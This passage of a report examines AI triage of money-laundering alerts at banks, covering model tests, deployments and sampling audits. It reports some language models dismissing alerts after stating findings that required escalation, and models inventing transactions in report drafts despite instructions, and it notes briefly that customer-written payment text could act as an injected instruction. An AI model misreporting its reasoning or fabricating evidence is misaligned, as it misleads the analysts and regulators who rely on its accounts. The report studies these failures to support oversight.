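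In Huyut's tests, one model, from the Qwen family, missed 24 listed people. In 17 of those cases, it correctly wrote that the name was a variant and the date compatible, which meant escalation under the policy, but then dismissed the alert. A simple software check can catch such contradictions by comparing the model's stated findings with its decision.

The other two models' reasons matched their decisions, but the reasons were wrong. Of the DeepSeek model's 21 misses, 20 involved small date discrepancies, most of which it called conflicts. The Gemma model's misses came mostly from treating reordered or mistyped names as different names. Checking whether reasons and decisions were consistent would have caught 17 of the three models' 62 misses.

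A counterfactual check probably wouldn't have caught the DeepSeek model's errors either. The model missed only one in 558 listed people whose dates agreed with the list. Its decisions depended on the date, as its reasons said, so changing the date would have changed the decision as expected. These checks can expose a stated reason that had no effect on the decision, but only someone who knows the right answer can tell when a reason is mistaken.

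### Invented facts and unstable answers

Language models can also invent evidence. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 to draft SARs from raw case data. The drafts were reasonable for simple cases, but when cases involved several suspects and long transaction histories, the models made up interactions and transactions, even when explicitly told to add nothing. Correcting the drafts took up all the time the models had saved. Naik and colleagues propose dividing the work among specialised agents, including one that checks the draft, and having an investigator revise the result.

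Newer models may invent less, and the drop in wrong numbers in the test by Torres and colleagues suggests that automatic checks help. But those checks cover only what the write-up contains. A program can easily confirm that a cited payment exists, but it has no simple way to detect that the agent overlooked a payment that mattered. Such omissions are the more dangerous error when an alert is dismissed, because a convincing case for closing it can leave out a crucial payment even if every sentence is accurate.

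Torres and colleagues also warn that a model may treat text in an untrusted document as an instruction. The same risk applies to text that customers write, such as payment references.

A model may also give different answers to the same alert. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) ran five models on financial tasks, 16 times under each set of conditions. At the setting meant to remove randomness, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave identical output every time, while a model with 120 billion parameters was only 12.5% consistent. Outputs can differ in wording and still recommend the same decision, so these results don't show how often a decision to dismiss an alert would change.

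The triage experiments don't establish whether a model's verdicts on individual alerts are consistent. Overall scores barely changed across the five runs by Nitarach and colleagues, but individual verdicts could still have changed. Torres and colleagues describe a test of whether the decision stays the same when equivalent transactions are reordered, but they report no result.

A bank could run the model on every alert twice and dismiss the alert only if both runs recommend dismissal. This would reduce random errors but do little about recurring ones, such as the DeepSeek model's misreading of dates, because the second run would probably make the same mistake.

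## What banks report from live use

Several banks have used models on live alerts for years, and in 2026 a few began handing whole investigations to language-model agents. These banks publish figures on speed, workload and alert numbers, but even the best-known users, such as HSBC and Starling, seem to have published nothing on how many reportable cases their software misses. The most informative account comes from two researchers who followed one bank's triage model for two years. The problems they found had little to do with the model's accuracy.

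### A triage model inside one bank

*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) studies an unnamed European bank that began its triage project in 2018. Gerlings attended the project's daily meetings and conducted 23 interviews between August 2020 and August 2021 with developers, model validators, investigators and the "capacity planners" who distribute the alerts.

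The bank ran its transactions through 70 to 100 rules. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then gave each alert from some of the simpler rules a score from 1 to 100. The bank tested two uses of this score. In the first, the software closed the lowest-scoring alerts without showing them to investigators. In the second, planners and investigators could see the score, and the software closed no alerts.

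Automatic closing cut the investigators' workload by about 20%. That is well below the 60% of alerts that the example bank dismisses, but the same cut would leave that bank with 8,000 alerts a month. Its analysts can work 9,000, so the backlog would stop growing. The European bank also received its alerts in batches. One investigator said the model reduced the risk of having too many people for the first 10 to 12 days of the month and leaving them idle for the rest.

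A dedicated team checked the closed alerts to see whether the model was staying within the level of risk that the bank had agreed to. When investigators close an alert, they write a comment giving the reason, but the model left only a score, which caused trouble when someone later needed to know why it had closed a particular alert. Suppose the model had closed an alert on two $9,900 cash deposits with a score of 12, and a large wire transfer by the same customer later raised another alert. The case investigator would find only the score and have to examine the deposits from scratch. One investigator called this kind of repeated work the main risk of the system.

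Auditors and regulators also ask about individual alerts, and a score isn't enough to answer their questions. A data scientist on the project doubted that anyone could fully explain why the model had closed some alerts and not others. A closure can still be correct if nobody can explain it, but the time spent looking for an explanation reduces the 20% saving, as does the checking team's work.

Automatic closing also separated the people who understood the model from those who understood money laundering. The developers could see its error rates and drift in the data. Planners received only counts of closed alerts, and investigators received nothing, because the bank wanted the model to be "completely invisible" to them. One investigator said that people look at where a customer lives and shops, but was unsure what information the model used. Responsibility for the closures moved from the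 investigators to the developers and data scientists. Apart from the checking team, nobody with an investigator's training could notice if the model was closing the wrong kind of alert.

When the bank showed the score instead, capacity planners liked it because they could send out the riskiest alerts first. One planner, told that an update might remove it, said "Don't take it away." Investigators, who saw each alert marked as high, medium or low risk, were less comfortable. One said that this "influences me quite a bit", and another thought that a low score might help some colleagues and prejudice others. A planner couldn't recall any document explaining the scores, and a planner also worried that investigators would waste time puzzling over the high ones.

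Gerlings and Constantiou suggest hiding the score from investigators or adding an explanation they can use. Their interviews show that the score affected how people approached an alert, but they don't show whether it made decisions worse. The paper also doesn't give the number of reportable alerts among those closed, although the checking team could presumably have counted them.

### When reviewers see the score first

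The investigators were describing automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People with this bias overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they act on its bad advice. Either error can lead an analyst to close a reportable alert because it had a low score.

The bias is better measured by how often people abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice than by how often they agree with the software. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, takes the first measure from an earlier review. Agreement rates don't show the bias because the software is usually right. An analyst who approved every one of the example bank's dismissals would almost always be right, yet would catch none of the reportable alerts. The same paper finds the evidence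 on time pressure inconclusive, so giving analysts more time may not cure the bias.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Alert review has the same imbalance in effort, since agreeing to close an alert may take a click, while escalating it means writing up a case.

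Professionals may resist automation bias better than the participants in most experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected it and four that didn't. In all four that didn't, experts did tasks from their own field. Many of the other studies used online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts doing realistic work did show the bias, it was much weaker.

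Two experiments with professional fraud analysts come closest to alert review, but they produced opposite results on the use of model scores. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three analysts approved or rejected real online purchases, half of them fraudulent. They were slowest and most accurate when they saw only the transaction data. Adding the model's score made them faster but much less accurate. Adding an explanation, which listed the features that had most affected the score, recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

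Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the merchant's real review queue. Analysts could also pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, and the researchers measured mistakes by the money they cost. This time the score helped analysts decide faster and better, and they escalated fewer than half as many purchases as they did without it. The researchers also included random and irrelevant explanations for comparison, and found no evidence that the genuine ones added any benefit beyond the score.

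The mix of cases may explain some of the reversal. If a purchase has a 15% chance of being fraudulent in the real queue, a similar one has a 50% chance in a sample that is half fraud. Analysts who relied on the model's usual score without adjusting for the balanced sample would have approved too many purchases. A bank that tests its own analysts should therefore give them harmless and reportable alerts in their real proportions, even though it will need many more alerts to assess how analysts handle the reportable ones.

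Fraud analysts, unlike money-laundering analysts, usually find out about their mistakes, because cardholders dispute fraudulent charges. The analysts can therefore learn when they were wrong to trust the score, and the merchant can calculate how much the errors cost. The merchant in these experiments already let software approve 82% of purchases and reject 3% without human review. It could judge that policy by the money it lost, but a bank has no comparable measure of the laundering it misses.

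These results suggest that explanations would do little to fix the trouble at the European bank. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals rated explanations that traced a path of payments higher than lists of features. But the ratings measured how clear and useful the explanations seemed, and Amarasinghe and colleagues cite several studies in which such opinions didn't predict how well people performed. A readable explanation would still help an auditor or a case investigator, who mainly needs to know what the model relied on.

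### Finding more with fewer alerts

HSBC has made claims about automation for longer than most banks. In 2017 it tried software from a start-up called Ayasdi. Fortune's *HSBC Is Teaming With This AI Startup to Fight Money Laundering* (2017) gives the start-up's account of the pilot, in which investigations fell by 20% with no reduction in the number of cases referred for more scrutiny. The software could still have missed suspicious activity, because the number of referrals would stay the same if investigators lost ten cases that merited scrutiny and referred ten harmless ones instead.

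HSBC first scored the alerts its rules produced to decide which to send to a person, according to Nish Ranatunga, the bank's head of financial crime risk models. *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O'Donogue, 2025) reports that the bank then made the scoring technology its main detection system. Ranatunga called the old rules inefficient.

The resulting system, built with Google, went live in the UK in the second half of 2021, according to *HSBC*, a case study by the research firm Celent. May (2023), in *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC*, reports that it raised 60% fewer alerts and identified two to four times as much suspicious activity. May was an HSBC executive writing on the blog of Google's cloud business, which sells the system, but he does explain how HSBC got these figures. The bank compared the 12 months after launch with the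 12 months before, adjusted for the season, and left out the first month in case a backlog distorted the result.

If the example bank achieved the same improvement, its 10,000 alerts would fall to 4,000 and the cases it found would rise from 500 to between 1,000 and 2,000. The false-positive share would drop from 95% to between 50% and 75%. No triage model could produce that rise in cases, because it can't find anything that the rules didn't flag.

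May says that having fewer alerts gave investigators more time for suspicious cases, so some of the extra findings in this comparison may come from closer attention rather than better alerts. He also doesn't report how many cases the new system missed that the old rules would have caught. A system that finds 1,000 cases could still have missed 200 of the original 500, and Intesa Sanpaolo's anomaly detection missed nearly half of what its rules had caught. A bank may reasonably accept such losses, as the Wolfsberg Group argues, but only if it knows what they are.

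OCBC has also put its model for finding money mules into live use. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the bank's existing rules, with three full-time analysts reviewing the alerts. Alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month, and the yield rate, apparently the share that analysts confirmed, rose from 61% to 89%. That implies roughly 270 productive alerts a month, up from about 130. But the new system had been live for only a month, and each of its alerts came with a written case for suspecting the customer. Analysts said this reduced the mental effort of triage. If it also made them more likely to agree with the system, part of the 89% is due to automation bias.

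### Agents in 2026

In a survey by the analyst firm Chartis Research, over 20% of banks had AI in full operation for money-laundering monitoring, mostly older kinds of machine learning and language processing. The agents that banks and vendors announced in 2026 take over more of the investigation, and differ from one another mainly in whether a person has to approve the result.

Starling, a British online bank, appears to have delegated the most to software. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that Starling's agent receives an alert, investigates it, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. At that speed, the agent could work through the example bank's 10,000 monthly alerts one at a time in about two days. Starling built the agent into its own core banking software, so it doesn't have to wait for records from other systems. The bank hasn't disclosed how much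 people review the agent's decisions, so analysts may be checking all of them or none. It also hasn't disclosed how many alerts the agent handles, how many are false positives or how long investigations took before.

Starling's recent history makes those details more important. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, fined it almost £29 million in 2024 for failings in sanctions screening and for opening accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. Among other failings, the bank had no management information on the volume of its sanctions alerts. When it published its results in May, it was still subject to restrictions dating from 2021 but said it was in the process of leaving them, according to PYMNTS's *Starling CEO Departing After 2 Years With Digital Bank* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the bank now keeps good records of what its agent does.

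FIS, a large supplier of banking software, requires an analyst to confirm its AI agent's recommendation before any case can close. The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude models and has been available to any US bank since October (The Paypers, 2026). Before it collects evidence, it compares the alert with what is normal for that kind of customer, to distinguish a shop's seasonal rise in takings from structuring. It links every statement to a source record. The system logs the recommendation and the analyst's decision, so a bank could easily count how often its analysts disagree with the agent.

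Amalgamated Bank in New York, which helped to design the agent, is the first bank to deploy it. Amalgamated Bank (2026) says that investigators will keep full authority over decisions, including whether to file a SAR. It projects that the agent will cut the time for first-level alert reviews by more than 90%, for second-level cases by about 98% and for writing SAR narratives by more than 80%. The bank based these projections on a comparison of its current process with what the agent should be able to do. FIS (2026) announced that investigations would shrink "from hours to minutes", whereas Amalgamated said they would shrink from days to minutes.

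The projected 90% cut would reduce a 20-minute review to 2 minutes. FIS cites research by AnChain.AI, another vendor, which found that analysts spend 40–60% of an investigation assembling data. If the agent did all of that work, the review would still take 8 to 12 minutes. To finish in 2 minutes, the analyst would have to spend at least three-quarters less time thinking about the evidence. A good summary might save some of that time, but to save the rest, the analyst would have to approve the agent's work on trust.

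Genpact, an outsourcing company that reviews alerts for banks, sells a similar product. It examines the customer's behaviour, transactions, profile and earlier alerts, then recommends the next step. The Paypers reports that the tool takes no regulated action without an analyst's approval, and that AMP, an Australian financial company, is among the first to use it. Genpact expects the tool to reduce handling time by up to 80% and total cost by up to 40%, but warns that results will vary between clients.

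Commerzbank, one of Germany's largest banks, describes a similar division of labour. Its former compliance chief, Hans-Georg Beyer, says in a McKinsey report that "all judgments remain with our team", according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks' transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. On its website, Commerzbank (2026) says that its people determine how much autonomy its AI has. This is a looser commitment, because they could give an agent a great deal of autonomy.

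In the same report, McKinsey says it has seen banks cut human processing time in these investigations by more than 40%, and that agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when checked against a checklist. It doesn't name these banks. Neither finding shows whether the agents missed more or fewer reportable alerts than analysts did, because a complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion.

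### Which figures come from measurement

The published numbers differ in the evidence behind them, even when they look alike. In the table, "measured" means that someone compared results from actual use, "projected" means that a company expects the result, and "asserted" means that a company reports a result without showing how it got it.

| Figure | Reported by | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% less work for investigators at a European bank | Gerlings and Constantiou | Measured in internal tests |
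| 60% fewer alerts and 2–4 times as much suspicious activity found at HSBC | May | Measured, year before against year after |
| Yield up from 61% to 89% at OCBC | Zhang and colleagues | Measured, one month live |
| 20% fewer investigations in HSBC's 2017 pilot | Fortune | Asserted by the vendor |
| A decision in 17 seconds at Starling | The Paypers | Asserted |
| Over 40% less human processing time | The Tribune | Asserted by McKinsey |
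| Over 90% less first-level review time at Amalgamated | The Paypers | Projected |
| Up to 80% less handling time with Genpact's tool | The Paypers | Projected |

The measured figures come from statistical models, and all but the first are for systems that raise alerts. For language-model agents that close alerts or recommend closing them, the public numbers are claims and projections about time. The best evidence on these agents' mistakes still comes from the tests on artificial data and on name screening.

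### Whether a person should approve every alert

KPMG's *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance* says that regulators "simply won't accept AI as the final actor on a case disposition". On the same page, KPMG says that agents are eliminating 80–90% of false-positive alerts in sanctions screening. If analysts no longer see those alerts, software is already the final actor on most false positives in sanctions screening. The practical reasons for having a person approve each closure are stronger than KPMG's appeal to what regulators will accept.

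Software tends to repeat its mistakes, as the model that misread dates in Huyut's test did. An agent that consistently missed some kind of laundering would dismiss every case of it. A bank's analysts have different habits, so a scheme that gets past one may not get past the next. People also seem to be better at deciding whether a customer's behaviour is reasonable, which is the central question in a laundering alert. According to CafeF's *McKinsey*, a Vietnamese news report on another McKinsey study, AI did worse on tasks that need this kind of judgement. An analyst who approves a closure can also answer for it later, as someone at the European bank had to when an auditor asked.

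Those who doubt the value of routine approval can accept all of this and still question how much analysts check. Since nearly all recommended dismissals are correct, an analyst who has approved several hundred in a row has little reason to open the records for the next one, especially with a queue waiting. Human review can be hasty, as it was when contractors hurried through Coinbase's backlog. A quick approval can even do harm, because it puts an analyst's name on a decision the software made, and the bank may mistake that for a safeguard.

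Human approval is also expensive. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* estimates that AI raises productivity by only 15–20% when it supports investigators. In a later McKinsey report, covered by The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, human oversight makes up 70–75% of the running cost of an agent that does a customer-service task in banking. McKinsey argues there that having a human in the loop is no longer sufficient, and lists checking samples instead of every output as one way to save money. It also warns that a bank should treat fewer checks as a decision about risk, not only about efficiency. McKinsey sells advice on installing these systems, so it has an interest in the savings.

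The same report gives a reason to keep some kind of check. In published evaluations, agents gave consistent answers in 72–100% of repeated runs, so the least consistent agent gave a different answer in 28% of them. A person who sees only one answer wouldn't know that the agent might have recommended the opposite on another run.

Which side is right depends on what share of wrong dismissals a quick approval catches. Suppose the example bank's analysts spend 2 minutes approving each of the 6,000 dismissals, or 200 hours a month. In the same time they could investigate 600 of them properly, at 20 minutes each. A random 600 would include about three of the 30 reportable alerts. Quick approval would therefore find more of them if it caught over 10% of the mistakes, which seems achievable for a trained analyst.

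A bank could find more reportable alerts by choosing the 600 from the dismissed alerts with the highest scores. In the earlier illustration, the 2,000 highest-scoring dismissed alerts contained 22 of the 30 reportable ones. Properly investigating 600 of those 2,000 would find six or seven, so quick approval would have to catch more than 22% of the 30 to do better. A random selection from all dismissed alerts finds fewer, but it is the only one of the three methods that lets the bank estimate how often the software is wrong across everything it dismisses.

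No one seems to have published that catch rate for money-laundering analysts. A bank could measure its own by taking old alerts that led to well-founded SARs, attaching a recommendation to dismiss, and putting them in the normal queue. A second group of analysts would see the same alerts without the recommendation. If the second group escalated 80% of them and the first only 30%, the recommendation would account for most of the first group's misses. The analysts mustn't know which alerts are tests, and the planted cases should be about as rare as real ones, or analysts will start looking for them.

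*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Changing the order of work would probably help more than awareness. If analysts had to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, it couldn't influence their first judgement, and every disagreement would be on record. But they would have to investigate each alert themselves, which would use up most of the time the agent was meant to save. A bank could do this for a small share of alerts and use the results to decide whether having analysts approve the agent's recommendations on the rest is worth the time.

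## What sampling dismissed alerts can and cannot prove

To learn how many reportable alerts its software has dismissed, a bank has to investigate some of the dismissed alerts. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that, for any filter that decides which items people see, checking the items it passes can't replace checking some of those it rejects. Suppose the example bank's analysts investigate all 4,000 alerts that reach them and make no mistakes. Their findings would be the same whether the software had dismissed 30 reportable alerts, none or 6,000. The bank could infer the number from those findings only by assuming something about how the dismissed alerts relate to the ones analysts see.

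Such assumptions can be badly wrong. *Laundromats*, a Delft study of money-laundering detection at Dutch banks, predicted that its classifiers would miss between 16% and 65% of the laundering, but they missed between 73% and 99%.

The alternative is a post-dismissal sample, in which people fully investigate a random selection of dismissed alerts. This requires no assumptions about the model, but a sample most banks could easily afford proves less than one might expect.

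### The rule of three

If the miss rate among dismissed alerts is *p*, a random sample of *n* contains no reportable alerts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That probability is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, and lower when *p* is higher. A bank that finds no reportable alerts in its sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

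If the example bank investigates 300 of its 6,000 dismissed alerts and finds nothing reportable, it can be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, or fewer than 60 misses that month. With 470 reportable alerts reaching a person, the capture rate could therefore be as low as 470 in 530, or 89%. The true rate in this example is 94%, but the bank can't establish that from the sample.

A sample can also contain no errors when the software is missing reportable alerts. At the example bank's true miss rate of 0.5%, this happens in about 22% of samples of 300 (0.995³⁰⁰). In more than one month in five, the bank would therefore record no errors even though its software had dismissed 30 reportable alerts. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns of the same problem in document searches, where a small sample of the discarded documents can misleadingly suggest that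 the search found everything.

The limit depends on the number of alerts reviewed and hardly at all on the number dismissed. A bank that dismisses 60,000 alerts a month also gets a limit of 1% from 300 clean reviews, but 1% of its dismissals is 600 alerts a month.

### What a stricter promise costs

To rule out *m* or more misses in a pile of *N* alerts, a bank needs about *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*m*)) clean reviews. This version of the rule allows for the fact that the bank never draws the same alert twice, which matters once the sample is a large part of the pile. The example bank's analysts can work 9,000 alerts a month and receive 4,000, so software dismissal leaves them capacity for 5,000 more:

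| Misses to rule out | Clean reviews needed | Share of the freed capacity | Guaranteed capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | 293 | 6% | 89% |
| 25 or more | 678 | 14% | 95% |
| 12 or more | 1,326 | 27% | 98% |
| 6 or more | 2,359 | 47% | 99% |
| Even one | 5,700 | 114% | 100% |

Ruling out six or more misses is feasible, but it takes nearly half as much work as the software saved. The true share is probably higher, because analysts have to investigate each sampled alert in full, while they can close many ordinary alerts after a quick look.

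Even a better audit design would require many reviews. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum number for any audit that keeps its error rate at 5% wherever the misses lie, even one that uses earlier results to choose each alert to review. If the audit must also always pass software that missed nothing, ruling out six misses in 6,000 alerts takes at least 950 reviews on average. The simple random sample needs about two and a half times as many.

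The promise also has to be true. The example bank's software misses 30 alerts a month, so a sample of 2,359 would contain about 12 of them, and the chance of finding none is less than one in a million. The bank could at least file SARs on those 12. A sample of 300 would find only one or two.

### When the sample contains misses

Finding a reportable alert in the sample raises the limit quickly. The table gives the results for 300 reviews out of 6,000, using the exact formula for a pile of that size:

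| Reportable alerts found | Best estimate of all misses | Upper limit (95% confidence) | Guaranteed capture rate | Chance of this result at the example bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 58 | 89% | 21% |
| 1 | 20 | 92 | 84% | 34% |
| 2 | 40 | 122 | 79% | 26% |
| 3 | 60 | 151 | 76% | 13% |

The example bank will most often find one or two missed reportable alerts in its sample, and could then promise a capture rate of only 84% or 79%. The best estimate is no more reliable. If the bank finds two, the two-sided 95% interval for total misses is 6 to 140, so the software could be excellent or could be losing almost a quarter of the reportable alerts.

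The Dutch Banking Association warns in its white paper that analysts' time is scarce, so samples tend to be small and have high margins of error.

### What lawyers learned from discarded documents

Litigation lawyers have worked on the same problem for years. A party to a lawsuit may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection too large to read, so its lawyers use software to find the likely ones and leave the rest unread. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines "elusion" as the share of unread documents that are relevant, which is the same measure as the miss rate of the dismissed pile. The paper notes that parties have been sanctioned for missing their stated targets.

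Some early sampling practice was poor. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the field developed "an odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, because a sample that size estimates elusion with a 2% margin of error. At the example bank, two percentage points of the dismissed pile is 120 alerts, equal to almost a quarter of the number of reportable alerts. The 2% margin is the worst case, in which half the documents in the pile are relevant. If the sample contained almost nothing relevant, the margin would be much smaller. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of grossly exaggerating how accurately samples can measure recall. It objects that people take a quoted margin of error to apply to recall, when it doesn't.

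A less obvious mistake is to keep sampling until a sample contains no missed cases. Lewis and colleagues describe legal teams that stop reviewing if a random sample of the unread documents contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, they use the sample to retrain the software, review more documents and draw another sample. The process is more likely to stop when a sample happens to miss the relevant documents that remain, so the final result makes the review look more complete than it is.

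The same thing could happen at a bank. Suppose its software has a miss rate of 1%, and the bank will expand automatic dismissal as soon as a monthly sample of 300 contains no misses. Each sample has a 5% chance of passing. Over 12 months, there is a 46% chance that at least one passes, even if the software hasn't improved.

The remedy is to fix the sample size and the pass mark in advance. Lewis and colleagues worked out such rules for legal reviews. If a random sample contains 30 relevant documents and the lawyers want 95% confidence that they have found 80% of everything relevant, they must keep reviewing until they have found 28 of the 30. Finding 24, which is 80% of the sample, would not give them that confidence.

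A bank's pass mark doesn't have to be zero. These plans all give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%:

| Misses allowed in the sample | Reviews needed | Chance that software with a 0.5% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 4 | 913 | 52% |
| 9 | 1,568 | 74% |

With the smallest sample, software twice as good as promised fails the test nearly four times out of five. The bank would then have to make the software more cautious and send more harmless alerts to analysts, which could easily cost more than reviewing a larger sample. Lewis and colleagues found a similar effect in experiments on a large text collection. For one topic, the most expensive of 100 trial reviews cost 14 times as much with 14 relevant documents in the sample as with 30, because the smaller sample made the review go on much longer than necessary.

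As in a retrospective test, the bank can't use the same sample to choose a cut-off and to prove that it works. If the bank changes the model after finding two misses, it needs a fresh sample to test the new model, since it designed that model around the old sample. It can still compare several cut-offs on one sample if it lists them beforehand. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that a bank can do this without losing confidence in the result by starting with the cut-off that dismisses the fewest alerts, perhaps only the 2,000 lowest-scoring, and moving to cut-offs that dismiss more until a test fails. It then uses the last cut-off that passed.

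### Pooling months

A legal team samples a fixed collection, but a bank's alerts keep arriving, so the bank can combine its monthly samples. At 300 reviews a month, the example bank would review 3,600 alerts in a year and expect to find about 18 reportable ones. That result would put the average miss rate below 0.74%, or about 44 misses a month, and guarantee a capture rate of at least 91%. This is only three points below the true rate, and the reviews take up 6% of the freed capacity.

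But it applies to the year's average. Suppose the miss rate is 0.2% for nine months, and then a new laundering scheme raises it to 1.4% for the last three. The average is still 0.5%, so the pooled sample looks the same as it would with a steady 0.5% rate, even though the software is now dismissing 84 reportable alerts a month. Monthly results would reveal the change sooner, because the sample would go from fewer than one miss a month to about four, although the first bad month could still be chance.

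Before pooling, a bank can check whether its alerts have changed. The Dutch Banking Association recommends the population stability index, which measures how far the distribution of a feature or a score has moved since an earlier period. The association treats a high value as a reason to investigate, since either a holiday season or a new kind of crime can cause one. A low value doesn't prove that the alerts are stable, because a few dozen launderers who imitate ordinary customers would hardly move a distribution of thousands of alerts.

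Whenever the bank changes its model or its cut-off, it has to start a new pool.

### Looking harder in some places

As the previous section showed, reviews find more mistakes among the dismissed alerts with the highest scores. In that section's illustration, the 2,000 dismissed alerts just below the cut-off contain 22 of the 30 reportable ones, and the 4,000 below those contain the other 8. If the bank reviews 200 alerts from the upper group and 100 from the lower, it will find 2.4 reportable alerts on average, compared with 1.5 if it picks 300 at random from all 6,000.

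The bank then has to weight the results to estimate the overall rate. Each review in the upper group represents 10 alerts, and each in the lower group represents 40. If analysts find three reportable alerts in the upper group and none in the lower, the estimate is 30 misses. Without weights, three misses in 300 reviews would suggest 60. A single miss found in the lower group would add 40 to the estimate, so the weighted figure can vary widely from month to month.

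The guarantee gets weaker, however. If reviewers find no misses in either group, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's method for combining groups puts the limit at about 181 misses, compared with 60 for an even sample of 300. Their method is cautious, but no valid method could get the limit much below 115, because the misses might all be in the lower group, where the bank has reviewed very few alerts. A bank with the capacity should draw an even sample, which is better for proving a limit, and add the targeted reviews, which are better for finding mistakes and adjusting the cut-off.

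High-risk customers may need a sample of their own. If 600 of the dismissed alerts concern them, an even sample of 300 from all dismissed alerts would include about 30 of these. Even if all 30 reviews were clean, the miss rate among such customers could still be nearly 10%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 236 clean reviews from that group alone.

For models that raise alerts themselves, the Dutch Banking Association suggests investigating cases just below the alert threshold, as US Bank once did, and extrapolating from those to the rest. It prefers this to random sampling because reportable cases are far rarer among customers who raised no alert than among dismissed alerts. Suppose again that 500 of the example bank's 2 million customers did something reportable that the rules missed. That is one in 4,000, so the bank would need some 12,000 random reviews to find three. The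 association admits that extrapolating rests on statistical assumptions and needs more work. The main assumption is that reportable cases become steadily rarer as scores fall, which a launderer using an old account with a regular salary would violate.

For the dismissed alerts of a triage model, a random sample is practical and no such assumption is necessary.

### Planted cases and blind reviews

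The planted cases suggested earlier for testing analysts can also be used to measure the software's capture rate. Staff disguise the names and dates in old SAR cases and run them through the software along with the month's real alerts. If the software passes all 59 planted cases to an analyst, the rule of three gives a capture rate of 95% or higher for cases of that kind, whereas showing 95% by sampling dismissed alerts took 678 clean reviews.

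Testing with planted cases requires far fewer cases than sampling dismissed alerts because every planted case is reportable, whereas only one dismissed alert in 200 is. But the result applies to all reportable alerts only if the planted cases are a random selection of them, and they aren't, because old SARs come from cases that somebody noticed. As Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out, relevant items found among those a filter let through aren't representative of all relevant items. Software trained on the bank's past SARs will do especially well on similar cases, so a bank should at least plant cases that weren't in the training data.

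The bank can also vary the cases, for instance by splitting the deposits across more accounts or reducing the amounts. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari treat each case and its variants as a single test, which fails if any variant gets past the filter. Ten variants of each of 59 cases therefore count as 59 tests, not 590, because the variants of a case resemble one another and tend to succeed or fail together. The guarantee covers only the kinds of variation the bank chose to test.

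The people who review the random sample shouldn't know that the software dismissed these alerts. If they did, they would expect each one to be harmless, which it almost certainly is, and the previous section's experiments suggest that this could affect their judgement. The bank can mix the 300 sampled alerts into the ordinary queue of 4,000, where nearly one alert in eight is reportable, and hide the scores so that analysts can't easily tell them apart. Lewis and colleagues assume a stricter separation in their legal reviews, where different people read the random sample, even though the client then pays twice for any document that both groups read.

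If the sample also includes some planted cases, the bank can measure how many reportable alerts these reviewers recognise.

### When the reviewers miss things

The calculations so far assume that analysts recognise every reportable alert they investigate. If they recognise at least a share *s* of them, the bank has to divide its limit on the miss rate by *s*. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the result is still a valid limit.

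If *s* is 80%, a clean sample of 300 limits the miss rate to 1.25% instead of 1%, or 75 misses instead of 60, and the guaranteed capture rate falls from 89% to 86%. The bank needs 375 clean reviews to lower the limit back to 60 misses. If reviewers find two reportable alerts in 300, the estimate likewise rises from 40 misses to 50.

The bank also has to measure *s*. If reviewers recognise 40 of 50 planted cases, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68%. Using 68% raises the upper limit on misses from 60 to about 88. Each of the two calculations has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the bank can claim only 90% confidence in the combined result. If the planted cases are easier to recognise than the ones the software dismisses, even 68% may be too high.

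Poor reviewing makes the software look better. At the example bank, perfect reviewers find no reportable alerts in the sample 22% of the time. That rises to 30% for reviewers who catch 80% of reportable alerts, and to 55% for those who catch 40%. A manager who wants to show that the software is safe therefore has no reason to give the reviewers more time. The Dutch Banking Association says that sampled cases often go through a simplified process, for example without contacting the customer, and advises caution in interpreting the resulting figures. Reviews as hasty as those of Coinbase's contractors would be almost worthless as a check.

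The opposite mistake, judging a harmless alert reportable, is less dangerous in the dismissed pile because it only makes the limit more cautious. Among the alerts that reach analysts, it inflates the capture rate. If 70 of the example bank's 470 SARs were defensive reports, the software would have captured only 400 reportable alerts, and a clean sample of 300 would guarantee a capture rate of 87% instead of 89%. A bank that files many defensive reports should also have experienced investigators check a sample of its SARs.

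### One rate for many risks

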